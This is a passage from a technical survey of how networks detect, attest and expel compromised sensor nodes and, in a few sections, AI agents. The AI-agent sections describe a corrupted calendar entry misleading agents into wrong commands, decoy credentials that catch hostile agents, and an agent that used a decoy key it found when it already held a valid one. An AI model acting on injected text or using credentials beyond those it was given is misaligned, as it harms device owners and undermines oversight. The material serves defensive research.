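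The watchdog counts the packets that A did not hear B forward. B may have dropped them, but another transmission may also have reached A at the same moment and interfered with B's signal, or the nodes may have moved apart. A cannot distinguish these cases, so it waits for repeated failures.

A lower threshold catches more hostile nodes but also reports more honest ones. Suppose, for example, that interference makes A miss 10% of B's transmissions, each independently. If B honestly forwards 100 packets, A will count about ten failures. If A reports B for more than 20 failures, it does so wrongly less than once in 1,000 such batches. With a threshold of 15, it does so about once in 25. But the higher threshold leaves room for a hostile node to drop a tenth of all packets on purpose, since this raises the expected count only to 19. Real interference tends to come in bursts, so an honest node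 would have more bad batches than this calculation suggests.

Marti and colleagues acknowledge this gap and several others. A can hear B transmit but cannot tell whether C received anything, so a hostile B can appear to forward a packet without delivering it. B can also fail to report a hostile C that drops the packet. A may also falsely report B, although the report might look suspect if S kept receiving D's acknowledgements along the route that A had reported as broken.

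The watchdog simulations had 50 nodes moving around a square of 670 by 670 metres for 200 seconds. When 40% of the nodes dropped all the data they should have forwarded, the watchdog and its routing extensions kept delivery above 80% on average. But in runs with no misbehaving nodes, the watchdogs made an average of 111 false reports, more than two per node, if the nodes moved constantly, and 39 if they paused for a minute between movements.

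These mistakes hardly affected delivery, because S responded to a report only by choosing another route. A node that often seemed to drop packets was probably out of range or in a crowded area, so avoiding it made sense even if it was honest. Permanently revoking nodes based on the same reports would have excluded honest ones from the network. Marti and colleagues thought a wrongly accused node should eventually regain its standing, but their simulations were too short to include this.

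Their measure of overhead counts the watchdog's very few extra transmissions but not the energy that nodes use to listen, so the low overhead they found does not show that a battery-powered sensor has enough energy to run a watchdog. Sensor nodes do stay in place, though, which removes one cause of false reports.

### Detecting copies of a node

Neighbours cannot detect every attack, however long they listen. An attacker who has extracted a node's keys can copy them onto other devices and place these in distant parts of the network, where each may behave normally towards its neighbours. *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Parno, Perrig and Gligor, 2005) proposes two ways for nodes to find such copies without a base station. Both assume that nodes are stationary, so the same identity appearing in two places indicates a copy.

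In the first, Randomized Multicast, each node signs and broadcasts a claim stating its identity and location. Its neighbours verify the signature and check that the location is plausible, given that they can hear the node. Some of them then forward the claim to witnesses, nodes they pick at random from the whole network. If a witness receives two claims with the same identity but different locations, it sends both to every node. Each node can check both signatures itself and stop communicating with every device that uses that identity. This is much stronger evidence than a watchdog's report, which relies on a single node's claim.

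The witnesses have to be random. If a fixed rule assigned them, the attacker could work out who they were and capture them first.

In a network of 10,000 nodes, 100 witnesses per location are enough to make detection likely. Suppose that 100 nodes hold a claim from the original node. Each of the 100 claims about a copy then has a 1% chance of reaching one of them, and the probability that all of them miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The network therefore detects a single copy with a probability of about 63%. In general, if n is the number of nodes, w the number of witnesses per location and L the number of locations at which the same identity appears, the probability of detection is at least

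1 − e^(−w²L(L − 1)/2n).

With two copies and the original, L is 3 and the probability rises to 95%. An attacker who makes many copies gains more influence but is much easier to detect.

This takes many messages, since 100 claims about every node must cross much of the network. The second variant, Line-Selected Multicast, sends only a few. Each node that relays a claim also stores it, so the nodes along the route form a line of witnesses. If a line from the original node crosses a line from a copy, the node at the crossing detects the conflict. In a simulation of random lines within a circle, five lines from each of the two locations crossed at least once in 95% of cases. Parno and colleagues also simulated radio networks with irregular shapes, and suggest adding lines or repeating the process where the detection rate is too low.

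The table compares one round of each variant in a network of 10,000 nodes with 40 neighbours each, using 100 witnesses or six lines per location. The growth rates come from Parno and colleagues. The other figures are calculations that assume 46-byte claims, full-length hops and the TelosB energy costs given earlier.

| | Randomized Multicast | Line-Selected Multicast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total messages for n nodes | n² | n√n |
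| Transmissions per node | About 1,460 | About 90 |
| Claims stored per node | 100 | About 90 |
| Radio energy per node | 4.6 J | 0.3 J |
| Energy per node to verify signatures | 2.7 J | 2.4 J |

The second variant saves most of the radio energy but little memory or computation, because every relay verifies and stores the claims it forwards. In total, one round takes about 13% of a TelosB's daily energy with the first variant and 5% with the second, so a network could run either one daily but not hourly. These figures are averages, and the load is uneven. In the simulations with 10,000 nodes, the busiest node handled seven times the average traffic in the first variant and four times in the second.

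Memory was the harder limit in 2005. Parno and colleagues assumed that a claim might shrink to 36 bytes, but even then 100 claims would fill about nine-tenths of a MICA2's working memory. A 40-byte signature alone exceeds that size, so 100 realistic claims would not fit. They suggest dividing the nodes into groups that announce their locations at different times, so that each node can delete one group's claims before the next group begins. This division would be unnecessary on a chip with 256 KB of memory.

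Both variants assume that nodes know their locations and stay there during a round, and that the attacker cannot invent new identities. The analysis also assumes that compromised nodes follow the protocol. A copy could stay silent instead, but its neighbours can refuse to deal with any node that skipped the last round. A copy is harder to catch if all its neighbours are compromised too, since no honest node then forwards its claim. An attacker who has captured k nodes could arrange copies around one another and gain the influence of k² nodes. To counter this, Parno and colleagues propose letting more distant nodes demand a location claim from any node whose traffic they often see.

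Neither variant can detect a captured node that the attacker has left in place and not copied.

### Intrusion detection on small devices

An intrusion-detection system looks for a wider range of suspicious behaviour, usually by comparing current traffic with rules or with patterns learned from earlier traffic. Lundqvist, Hadzic and colleagues note in *Lightweight Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection on IoT Devices* that relatively few studies have tested learned detectors under realistic resource limits.

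Ieropoulos and colleagues connected a real ESP32 with a temperature and humidity sensor to a small Wi-Fi network and recorded its traffic for 24 hours while a script launched attacks at random times. The attacks included attempts to overwhelm the device with traffic and to intercept its communication. The researchers trained two detectors on this recording. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 99% accuracy. A small neural network reached 96% and took up 26 KB, which would fill about a twentieth of the ESP32's working memory if stored there.

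The 99% accuracy may overstate how well the detector works, because most of the recorded traffic was normal and a program that never raised an alarm would also have scored well. The neural network's accuracy was already around 90% at the start of training, which may reflect this imbalance. The training and test data also came from one device, whose simple traffic hardly varied. Ieropoulos and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study. It shows that a detector fits on such a device, but not how often the detector would raise false alarms in an ordinary home.

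Running a detector can use very little energy. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports tests of a detector on a microcontroller with a Cortex-M4F processor. Checking one window of data took 0.72 to 1.10 milliseconds and an estimated 54 to 82 µJ, depending on the version, and the model needed 24 to 40 KB of permanent memory. On a TelosB, 82 µJ is enough to send about 14 bytes. The energy estimates combine measured running times with the power draw in the chip's datasheet, and they exclude the work of turning raw signals into the detector's inputs. The detector was tested on anomalies in general rather than network attacks, and it scored a random anomalous example higher than a random normal one 84% of the time.

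If a check takes this little energy, collecting the evidence and telling others about it will often use more. Recent network-wide systems have to do both. Many protect RPL, a standard routing protocol for low-power networks. Each node in RPL advertises a rank that indicates its position relative to the root. A compromised node can advertise a falsely low rank to attract traffic, or a falsely high one to avoid forwarding it.

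*Trust-Aware Distributed and Hybrid Intrusion Detection for Rank Attacks* (2025) compares two systems from the University of Coimbra that detect rank attacks. In both, each node checks every five seconds whether the rank of its parent, the neighbour through which it sends its data, has changed by more than one hop. In the distributed version, a node that counts five violations within 30 seconds stops using that parent and warns others. In the hybrid version, the node instead sends an alert to three designated nodes, which put the suspect on a network-wide blacklist after three independent alerts.

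The researchers added a trust score between 0 and 1 to both versions. A quarter of the score depends on how many packets a node has forwarded successfully. The rest depends on how often it changes parents, its remaining battery, its link quality, its movement and the opinions of its neighbours. The network flags a node as suspect if it scores below 0.5, and isolates it only if the low score persists. An uncompromised node with a weak battery and a poor link will therefore lose trust too, but the network won't isolate it over a brief disturbance.

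They tested the systems in simulations of a hospital ward with 30 nodes, seven of them mobile, running each scenario five times for ten minutes. Trust scores significantly reduced false alarms in both versions. Without them, false alarms rose especially when nodes moved, because a change of route can look like a false rank. In the distributed version, wrongly isolating parents also forced nodes to find new routes, which lost packets. The hybrid version with trust scores missed no attacks, and it used less processor time and delivered data with less delay than the distributed version. The researchers judged the extra energy use acceptable for battery-powered devices. These are good results for a small network, but the simulated attackers did not coordinate. Three compromised nodes working together could supply three alerts against an honest one.

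Sun, Johnsson and Banerjee (2026), in *Rethinking IoT Intrusion Detection*, obtained even better scores from simpler evidence. They simulated networks of 5 to 20 nodes and trained a neural network on how much the nodes transmitted and received. It reached F1 scores between 0.990 and 0.999 for three kinds of routing attack. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A detector that used only routing messages scored between 0.957 and 0.984.

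This detector classifies the whole network as normal or under attack but does not identify the attacker, which seriously limits its use for revocation. The radio measurements came from the simulator's logs. In a real network, nodes would have to use energy to send their counts to the collection point, and a compromised node could send false ones. Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of attack, behaviour and network size, and have not yet tested whether a model trained on one kind of attack recognises another.

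Sun and colleagues cite earlier work by Kaveh and colleagues in which detectors trained on one variation of an attack sometimes performed poorly on others. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection for Evolving RPL IoT Attacks Using Incremental Learning*, Bas, Kaya and colleagues (2025) found that further training on new attacks restores performance and takes less time than retraining from scratch, but someone must first recognise and label the new attack. In *Towards Intrusion Detection Systems for RPL-based IoT Networks using Foundation Models*, Lunderbye, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) adapted a large pretrained model to distinguish four types of routing attack, with promising results on simulated data. Knowing the type of attack may help an operator respond, but expelling the compromised node also requires identifying it.

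### When most accusations are false

When compromised nodes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest nodes than compromised ones. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 nodes, 10 are compromised. The detector catches 95% of compromised nodes and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. One check of the whole network flags, on average, 9.5 compromised nodes and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged nodes are compromised, so expelling every flagged node would remove more than ten honest nodes for each compromised one.

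In a laboratory test where half of the nodes were compromised, the same detector would have an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.16 in the hypothetical network. An F1 score from a test with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to performance in a network with few, unless the researchers also give the false-alarm rate.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more attackers, since a perfect detection rate would only raise the number of compromised nodes caught from 9.5 to 10. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before correct accusations were as common as false ones. Alternatively, the network could require two neighbours to flag a node, which would catch nine compromised nodes and only one honest one if the neighbours' errors were independent. But neighbours often make the same mistake, because a node with a failing radio looks suspicious to all of them. Repeating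 the check every day also produces new mistakes, which accumulate if accusations never expire.

### Detecting a misled AI agent

With AI agents, the only evidence of compromise may be the meaning of a message. In the meeting-room experiment by Zhan and colleagues, one corrupted calendar entry led agents to send wrong lamp commands. The agents had permission to send those commands, so a detector that looked only at traffic would have had no grounds to flag them.

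To recognise such an error, a detector must compare the command with what the user wanted. A fixed rule can block commands that an agent should never give, such as unlocking a door at night, but turning on a lamp is wrong only in some circumstances. A second language model could judge whether each message fits the request, but this takes time and computing power, and the second model could make the same mistake if it reads the same corrupted calendar.

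The owner can detect a compromise without interpreting messages by planting a decoy credential that no legitimate user needs and treating any attempt to use it as a sign of compromise. This takes almost no energy, because the server only has to compare each credential it receives with the decoy.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested a decoy on AI agents with a mock database. When an agent used the decoy, a gateway in front of the database refused all requests from that agent for 15 minutes, even those with a valid key. In one trial with five attacking agents, three used the decoy, and the gateway revoked them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after they received the decoy. It refused all 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access.

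The gateway revoked each agent the first time it used the decoy, so most of the 39 to 59 seconds was the time the agents took to try it. In a separate test on a cloud server, the gateway acted on an alert from a decoy login, and the attacking client's next request failed at most 303 milliseconds after that login began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests in the same test. But the gateway has nothing to act on if an attacker never touches the decoy. In an early trial, an agent ignored all the decoys because it had found a real key that the database was leaking.

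In a larger experiment with 60 sessions, Ghifiardi compared a database that leaked its key with two in which the leak had been fixed, one of which also had a decoy. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the other 40. The decoy led to the agent's revocation in 19 of 20 sessions but prevented no additional thefts. It helped by showing which client was hostile, which an owner needs to know before revoking anything.

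The decoy also caused a false alarm in one of three trials with legitimate agents driven by language models. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. In another trial the agent saw the decoy and left it alone, and in the third it ran out of time. Three trials are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A person or an ordinary program with a working key would have little reason to try another, but a language model may use whatever credential looks helpful. All the agents used small models, with 4 or 9.7 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

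Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding with a narrow revocation that the owner can reverse. The 15-minute limit restores a wrongly revoked agent's access without anyone intervening, but it also restores access to a hostile agent if nobody has investigated it by then.

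## Checking a device's software remotely

Remote attestation can sometimes expose a captured node that behaves normally on the radio, because the node has to give evidence of the software it holds. The device that checks the evidence, usually the base station, is the verifier. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the node a random number, the challenge.
2. The node computes a digest of the challenge and its program memory, using a secret key that it shares with the verifier.
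3. The node returns the digest.
4. The verifier, which knows what the memory should contain, computes the same digest and compares the two.

Because the challenge is new each time, the node cannot reuse an old answer. The messages are short, and most of the energy goes into reading memory. At 9 µJ per 16-byte block, computing a digest of a TelosB's 48 KB of program memory would take about three seconds and use about 28 mJ, as much energy as sending 4,800 bytes. An hourly check would use just over 1% of the daily energy of a node that mostly sleeps, and a check every minute would use nearly three-quarters.

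The verifier can't trust the answer if the attacker controls everything on the node. Hostile software could keep a copy of the original program, compute the digest over that copy with the node's key, and return what the verifier expects. The check therefore has to depend on something the attacker can't control. Some designs rely on the speed of the processor, and others add a small amount of protected hardware.

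### Checks that rely on timing

SWATT, which Seshadri and colleagues published in 2004, needs no special hardware and no secret stored on the node. The verifier sends a challenge that determines the order in which the node reads its memory, and each step of the calculation depends on the one before. To give the correct answer, a node with altered memory has to check at every read whether that address was changed and, if so, fetch the original value from elsewhere. The extra work delays its answer, and the verifier rejects late answers.

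SWATT makes about n ln n reads to cover n addresses, which leaves about a 1 in n chance of missing any particular address. For 48 KB, that is about 530,000 reads. If hiding a change to the software added three processor cycles to each read, a node running at 8 MHz would answer 0.2 seconds late.

This works only if the honest code is as fast as possible, since an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to hide changes. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia and colleagues, 2009) challenged the approach with two general attacks, both tested on commercial sensor nodes. One builds hostile behaviour out of the node's own legitimate code, and the other compresses the program to make room for hostile code. The paper also described specific attacks on SWATT and a related scheme called ICE. In a talk of the same title, Francillon argued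 that the two schemes would be difficult to fix.

Perrig, one of SWATT's designers, published a refutation, and the critics then reasserted their attacks. Li, McCune and Perrig (2011) later conceded an important part of the argument, writing that proving a program of any appreciable complexity to be as fast as possible "remains an open problem" and has been a significant hurdle for every software-only proposal. Without such a proof, a verifier can establish only that an answer arrived sooner than the fastest published attack could have produced it.

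Li and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with VIPER, in which a computer's main processor checks the software on its network card. A card with unmodified software took 2,202 nanoseconds on average to answer, with a standard deviation of 4. The forgeries they considered added at least 280 nanoseconds, so the processor could easily detect them. They also considered a card that gets the answer from another computer. In theory this would add at least 325 nanoseconds, and the version they built took about 44 microseconds in total.

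These margins depend on a short, predictable connection inside one machine. Sending one byte at 250 kbps takes 32 microseconds, more than 100 times the smallest delay VIPER has to detect. SWATT's longer calculation gives a sensor network a larger margin, but if nodes wake every 100 milliseconds to check for messages, the waiting time can vary by 0.2 seconds over two hops, which is as long as the attacker's delay in the example above. The nodes along the route would therefore have to stay awake during the check. The verifier also has to rule out outside help, because a laptop hidden near a TelosB could compute the answer much faster than the node.

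SCUBA, a sensor-network protocol from 2006, avoids long routes by having the base station check the nodes within its range, which then check their own neighbours, and so on. A node that passes can then repair the rest of its memory, so the owner may not have to expel it. But SCUBA uses ICE, one of the two schemes that Castelluccia and colleagues attacked.

Surminski presents RealSWATT, a software-only check for devices that must meet strict deadlines while the check runs. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) describes a software-only method that needs no secrets, trusted hardware or assumed limit on the attacker's computing power. This method requires a trusted verifier next to the device, so it could help a technician who has collected a suspect node but not a base station many hops away.

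### Checks that rely on a small hardware anchor

Francillon and Perito, two of the critics, later worked with El Defrawy and colleagues (2012) on an alternative called SMART. The team considered software-only methods too weak and separate security chips too expensive for simple devices. SMART puts the attestation code in read-only memory and the key in a location that the processor can read only while that code is running. The code has to run from its first instruction to its last, so hostile software cannot jump into the middle of it to read the key. Hostile software elsewhere on the node cannot forge an answer to a challenge, though it can still stop the node from answering.

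SMART needs only small changes to the logic that connects the processor to its memory. El Defrawy and colleagues applied them to the AVR and MSP430, the processor families used in the MICA2 and Telos. The changes are made in the chip, so an owner cannot add them to nodes already in the field. Unlike SWATT, SMART does not require the device to answer by a deadline, so the answer can cross any number of hops.

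*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) introduced VRASED, the first hardware/software system for remote attestation with formally proved security properties, covering both its design and its implementation. The proof rules out mistakes that testing might miss, as long as the chip behaves as modelled. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip or measures its power use.

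That exception matters for the networks considered here because an attacker who extracted a SMART node's key by measuring its power use, as de Meulenaer and Standaert did with ordinary nodes, could answer every challenge correctly while running any software. A small hardware anchor therefore protects against infection over the radio, but against physical capture only if the chip also resists tampering.

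An attacker can also waste a node's energy by sending it false challenges. At 28 mJ per answer, about 2,000 of them would use as much energy as a TelosB normally uses in a day. A node should therefore confirm that a challenge comes from the verifier before it starts reading memory.

### Checking a whole network at once

If a base station checks each node separately, the nodes nearest to it have to relay every exchange. In a network of 10,000 TelosB nodes with 40 neighbours each, a base station at the edge would have about 20 nodes in range, and each of those would relay around 500 exchanges per round. At 2.57 mJ per transmission, this would use about 2.6 J, or 5% of a node's daily energy. If the base station also waited for each node to finish before challenging the next, a round would take about eight hours, because each node needs three seconds to read its memory.

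Collective attestation avoids both problems. In SEDA, which Asokan and colleagues introduced in 2015, the nodes form a tree with the verifier at the top. Each node passes the challenge down to its children, checks their responses, and sends one combined result up to its parent. In the same network, each node would transmit about twice per round, using less than 10 mJ, so reading memory would use the most energy, at 28 mJ. All nodes could read their memory at the same time. If the farthest node were 30 hops away and each hop added an average wait of 50 milliseconds, a round would take about six seconds, not counting collisions and lost packets.

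A combined result, such as a count showing that 9,990 of 10,000 nodes passed, may not identify the ten that the owner needs to revoke. If the nodes add the two-byte identity of each node that failed, ten failures take 20 bytes. A list with one bit for every node would take 1,250 bytes, or 16 secured 802.15.4 frames. Nodes that do not answer are also a problem, because they may be compromised, out of battery or out of range.

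SEDA assumes that attackers change only software. Physical capture does more damage here than when the verifier checks nodes individually. In the example, each of the 20 nodes nearest the base station has about 500 others below it. An attacker who extracted the key of one of those 20 could report that all 500 had passed, whether or not they had.

Some later protocols try to limit this by having nodes check regularly that their neighbours are still present, on the assumption that an attacker has to take a node offline to extract its key. An attacker can defeat this defence by extracting the key through power measurements, because the node keeps working throughout. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) reviews 40 collective protocols and sorts the defences against physical attack into five broad categories. Earlier papers had each defined security informally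 and in their own way, so the review sets out nine common properties, one for authenticating the verifier and eight for the attestation itself. Two protocols described as secure may provide different properties, so an owner comparing them has to check which of the nine each one provides.

### What a pass proves

A pass shows that the expected software was in the measured memory at the time of the check, provided the key or the timing assumption held. It does not show what the software was doing. Most schemes measure only program memory, because working memory changes constantly and the verifier cannot predict its contents. *C-FLAT*, published in 2016, points out that an attacker can take control of a running program without changing it, for example by making it execute its own instructions in an unintended order. Its scheme therefore reports the path the program took, and the verifier compares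 it with the legitimate paths.

Passing a check also doesn't show that a device will stay free of hostile software, which can arrive just after the check, or remove itself beforehand and return. DICE, an industry standard for attestation on microcontrollers, measures each layer of software as the device starts. Researchers have exploited the gap between measuring software and using it to install lasting malware on a device that still passed.

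More frequent checks shorten the gap between them but use more energy. In *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik have the device measure itself on a schedule and store the results for the verifier to collect later. This can reveal an infection that came and went between collections, as long as a measurement took place during it. If a device measures itself once an hour at a random time, a 15-minute infection has a 25% chance of being caught by the measurement, but the chance may be zero if the attacker can predict the schedule.

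A network can also save energy by attesting only nodes that already look suspicious. In *Unity is strength!*, Illiano, Steiner and Lupu (2017) combined attestation with a low-energy comparison of sensor readings in three ways. In their analysis and simulations, the combinations detected 96–99% of malicious data, close to the rate for attestation alone, and increased power use by 1–10%.

This could help with the false accusations described earlier. Attesting only the 110 or so nodes flagged in the hypothetical network of 10,000 would use about 3 J, compared with 280 J for attesting every node. It would clear honest nodes that were flagged only because of a poor radio link. It would also clear any compromised node whose key the attacker had extracted, so where physical capture is likely, a pass would not prove that a node is uncompromised.

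### Attesting an AI agent

For an AI agent, a digest can cover the operating system, the agent's program and the model's weights. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports attestation times on a server whose hardware isolates the agent from the rest of the machine. Averaged over 100 runs, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Attesting a user's input and the agent's output added about 0.2 seconds. The server can avoid most of these delays by reusing earlier attestation reports, but those reports are older evidence of what it is running.

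A phone or home computer may have a protected area of its processor, but running an entire language model inside it is slow. *AttestLLM* (2025) found that this increased response time by 473% and energy use by 88% for models stored at 4 bits per weight, and by 626% and 247% at 8 bits. Its method instead runs the model in ordinary memory and hides a pattern, called a watermark, in the model's weights. Protected hardware checks for the watermark at intervals while the model generates text, for example ten times in a response of 1,000 tokens (word fragments).

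The added delay was on average 62 times smaller than when the whole model ran in protected hardware, and the added energy use was 30 times smaller. This implies increases of roughly 9% in delay and 6% in energy use. The watermark barely affected the quality of the models' output. The resources needed for attestation are therefore not a serious obstacle on a device that can already run a language model.

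Checking many agents frequently also adds little overhead, at least on large computers. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested repeated attestation of AI agents on supercomputers. Detecting a change took half the interval between checks on average, or 0.5 seconds with checks every second and 5 seconds with checks every ten seconds. With checks every second and a mixed workload, the overhead rose from 1.10% for 10 agents to 4.01% for 500.

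The verifier must also confirm that the evidence comes from the machine it is connected to. Attested TLS combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections. Sardar (2026) reports a vulnerability in every implementation that carries out attestation during the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens a connection. A security company had not found the vulnerability in an extensive audit, and it received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

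Even a perfect implementation would not detect prompt injection. The agents misled by the corrupted calendar entry in the meeting-room experiment ran their original programs and models, so digests of those would have matched. C-FLAT's approach would not help much either, because a program usually performs the same operations on a language model's weights whether the text is honest or hostile, and only the resulting numbers differ.

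Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that agents can acquire new tools while they run without changing the digest of their program. An agent that has passed as a code writer could therefore gain access to a web browser without failing a check. Zhou's design adds a digest of the agent's tools to its certificate and refuses access if the current tools no longer match. In the basic version, verification takes 97 microseconds. Zhou leaves the agent's conversations and memories out of the digest because they change constantly, so the check does not detect text injected into them.

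Where protected hardware is unavailable, Zhou suggests rerunning a sample of the agent's past steps with the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. If n randomly chosen steps all match, the verifier can conclude with confidence 1 − α that the share of steps that would fail the comparison is at most

1 − α^(1/n).

If 100 rerun steps all match, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of steps would fail to match. Rerunning steps can reveal that someone has replaced the model, but each check needs another model call, and models differ in how consistently they reproduce their own output. Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in this consistency across nine models. The check would normally miss injected text, because rerunning a step that contained it would produce the same bad output.

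Attestation can still help an investigator afterwards. Zhou's agents keep a signed log with digests of what each one received and produced, which an investigator can use to find the step where hostile text entered. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system with a similar log. All of its checks on a request with one tool call take about 174 microseconds on a laptop. In a short test, the system detected changed entries and forged signatures. It did not detect the deletion of the last entries, which would cover the agent's most recent actions, because the system does not record how long the log should be.

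A valid attestation does not mean that an agent still has permission to act, because its software can stay the same after its owner revokes it. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) calls attestation "a point-in-time operation" that proves which code a machine loaded, and adds regular heartbeats as evidence of continuing authority.

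## Deciding whom to expel without a central authority

When a detector or attestation check casts suspicion on a node, other nodes must decide whether to expel it. Its neighbours can observe it best, but any of them may be compromised and accuse it falsely. Some protocols therefore require several neighbours to agree, so that one compromised node cannot expel an honest one by itself. Others let a single neighbour decide but expel it along with the node it accuses, so that an attacker loses a node with each false accusation.

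### Votes that never expire

In 2003, Chan, Perrig and Song added a voting scheme to the random pairwise keys described earlier. Suppose m nodes each share a key with node B. Before deployment, the owner gives each of them a secret value that serves as its vote against B, and hashes for checking the other votes. To vote, a node broadcasts its secret to the whole network. After t valid votes, all m nodes delete the keys they share with B.

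A node cannot take back a vote, and the others count it for as long as the network runs, so mistaken votes add up. Chan and colleagues later illustrated this with a network in which every node mistakes a neighbour for a compromised one once a month, and three votes are enough to expel. An honest node then lasts about three months. If each mistake is equally likely to fall on any node, 58% of honest nodes will have collected three votes after three months, and 94% after six.

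*On the Distributed Revocation of Nodes in Sensor Networks* (Muralidharan, 2004) describes other weaknesses in the scheme. Nodes send voting values unencrypted when they set up links, so an eavesdropper can save the values and later use them to forge votes. A node also cannot be expelled once fewer than t neighbours remain to vote against it, so a compromised node can protect itself by helping to expel harmless neighbours.

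### Votes that count for one session

Chan and colleagues published a replacement in 2005, in which votes expire and most of the traffic stays near the accused node. The owner prepares a separate secret for each node in each voting session, so 10,000 nodes with six sessions each require 60,000 secrets. Each secret is a polynomial and each vote is one point on it, as in the threshold secret sharing described earlier, so anyone who hears t votes can work out the coefficients.

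A node carries votes against every node it shares a key with, and most of those are far away. To stop a captured node from using all its votes, the owner encrypts each vote with a value called a mask and gives the mask to the vote's target. The target hands over the mask only when it sets up a link with the neighbour that holds the vote, and the neighbour drops the link if the target refuses. A captured node can therefore unlock votes only against nodes within its own radio range.

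A session against B has five steps:

1. A neighbour that detects misbehaviour broadcasts its vote around B, with hashes from a Merkle tree that prove the vote is genuine.
2. The first vote starts a timer on each neighbour that hears it, and other neighbours that have detected the misbehaviour add their votes.
3. When its timer ends, each neighbour counts the votes. If it has at least t, it reconstructs the polynomial and broadcasts a hash of the coefficients to the whole network.
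4. Every node that shares a key with B already stores a hash of that hash. It checks that the two match and deletes its key.
5. If there are fewer than t votes, the session fails and its votes become worthless. The neighbours report this to the base station and ask B for the next session's masks.

The timer must run for more than twice the time a message takes to cross the neighbourhood, because neighbours may start their timers one crossing time apart and votes take another crossing time to arrive. A node that detects misbehaviour late in a session might miss the deadline, so it votes in the next session as well.

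Suppose sessions last one minute and each honest node still receives one mistaken vote a month. The chance that two more independent mistakes follow the first in time to expel the node is less than one in 100 million. But neighbours' mistakes are not always independent. If a node's radio starts to fail, several neighbours may accuse it within the same minute, and the timer does not protect against that.

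The 2005 protocol also uses much less airtime than the 2003 scheme. In a network of 10,000 nodes, a vote with its hashes is roughly 280 bytes, or four secured 802.15.4 frames. With a threshold of five votes, every relay in the 2003 scheme must send about 20 frames. In the 2005 protocol, the votes travel only four to six hops, and the rest of the network relays a single 20-byte hash.

### What a successful vote proves

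Chan and colleagues define five properties that a distributed revocation protocol should have, and prove that theirs has them under certain assumptions:

- Completeness: if at least t honest neighbours detect a compromised node, the whole network expels it permanently.
- Soundness: the network expels a node only if at least t members agreed to it.
- Bounded time: the decision and the expulsion take no longer than a fixed time from the first vote.
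- Unitary revocation: once one part of the network has expelled a node, all other parts do so within the time a message takes to cross the network.
- Resistance to revocation attacks: the number of honest nodes that compromised nodes can expel is at most a fixed multiple of their own number.

The protocol expels an honest node if t captured neighbours vote against it, and every proof, including the proof of soundness, still holds. Chan and colleagues accept this because the network cannot distinguish t liars from t honest witnesses.

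The fifth property limits the damage. Suppose that t = 5 and no node has more than 20 neighbours that can vote against it. Four captured nodes can then expel nobody, but five in the same neighbourhood can expel up to 20 honest nodes. In general, c captured nodes can expel at most 4c honest nodes. Without masks, each captured node could vote against all of the roughly 4,700 nodes it shares keys with, and the limit would be 940c.

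Requiring more votes to expel a node makes false expulsions harder but also protects real attackers. If an attacker captures 5% of nodes at random and each node has 20 voting neighbours, about 7.5% of nodes have three or more captured neighbours, and only 0.3% have five or more. But if each of 20 honest neighbours has a 30% chance of noticing an attack, raising the threshold from three votes to five reduces the chance of expelling the attacker from 96% to 76%. An attacker who can choose which nodes to capture will pick ones that are close together, so the 7.5% and 0.3% figures are optimistic.

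### Storage and assumptions

Each node must store about log₂ m hashes for every vote it might cast, in every session. With 4,700 possible targets, six sessions and 20-byte hashes, the hashes take about 7 MB. That is over four times the program memory of the largest nRF54L15 and more than 90 times the 75 KB that the keys take, although Chan and colleagues describe the overhead as only a small factor above that of the keys. In a network of about 530 nodes with 250 keys each, the hashes take 240 KB, which fits on a current chip but not on a Telos.

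The proofs assume that nodes do not move, that some other mechanism detects copied nodes, and that messages between honest nodes always arrive within a known time. Each node must also have enough honest neighbours to reach the threshold, and new nodes may join only while no vote is in progress.

The protocol assumes that all of a node's neighbours can see the misbehaviour that starts a vote, and this assumption limits its use more than any other. Chan and colleagues suggest reacting only to obvious signs, such as repeated spurious transmissions or a long silence. If a node drops packets from just one neighbour, the others have little evidence of it. Clulow and Moore point out in *Suicide for the Common Good* that an attacker can exploit this by misbehaving in front of fewer than t witnesses.

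The protocol still needs a base station to supply new sessions when the old ones run out, expel nodes that have too few links, and deal with any node that keeps starting votes that fail. Muralidharan, who also worked on the 2005 protocol, warned that central revocation may be faster than voting if a central computer must track every node's links.

Moore and colleagues also found that a node that set up a path key with B after deployment keeps trusting B after the others have expelled it. Such a node cannot check the final hash, because only nodes that received a key for B from the owner can do so. Closing this gap requires storing even more hashes.

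### Accusers that give up their own membership

Clulow and Moore proposed letting a node expel another on its own authority if the accuser leaves the network too. They called this suicide, and it is also known as mutual revocation. The accuser broadcasts a signed message naming itself and the accused, and every other node stops dealing with both.

An attacker can still make false accusations, but each one uses up a captured node, so c captured nodes can remove at most c honest ones. An honest node belongs to the network only to serve it, so it should give up its membership to remove an attacker. This reasoning applies when one owner has deployed all the nodes. Moore and colleagues note that it is weaker in a file-sharing network, where participants have their own interests.

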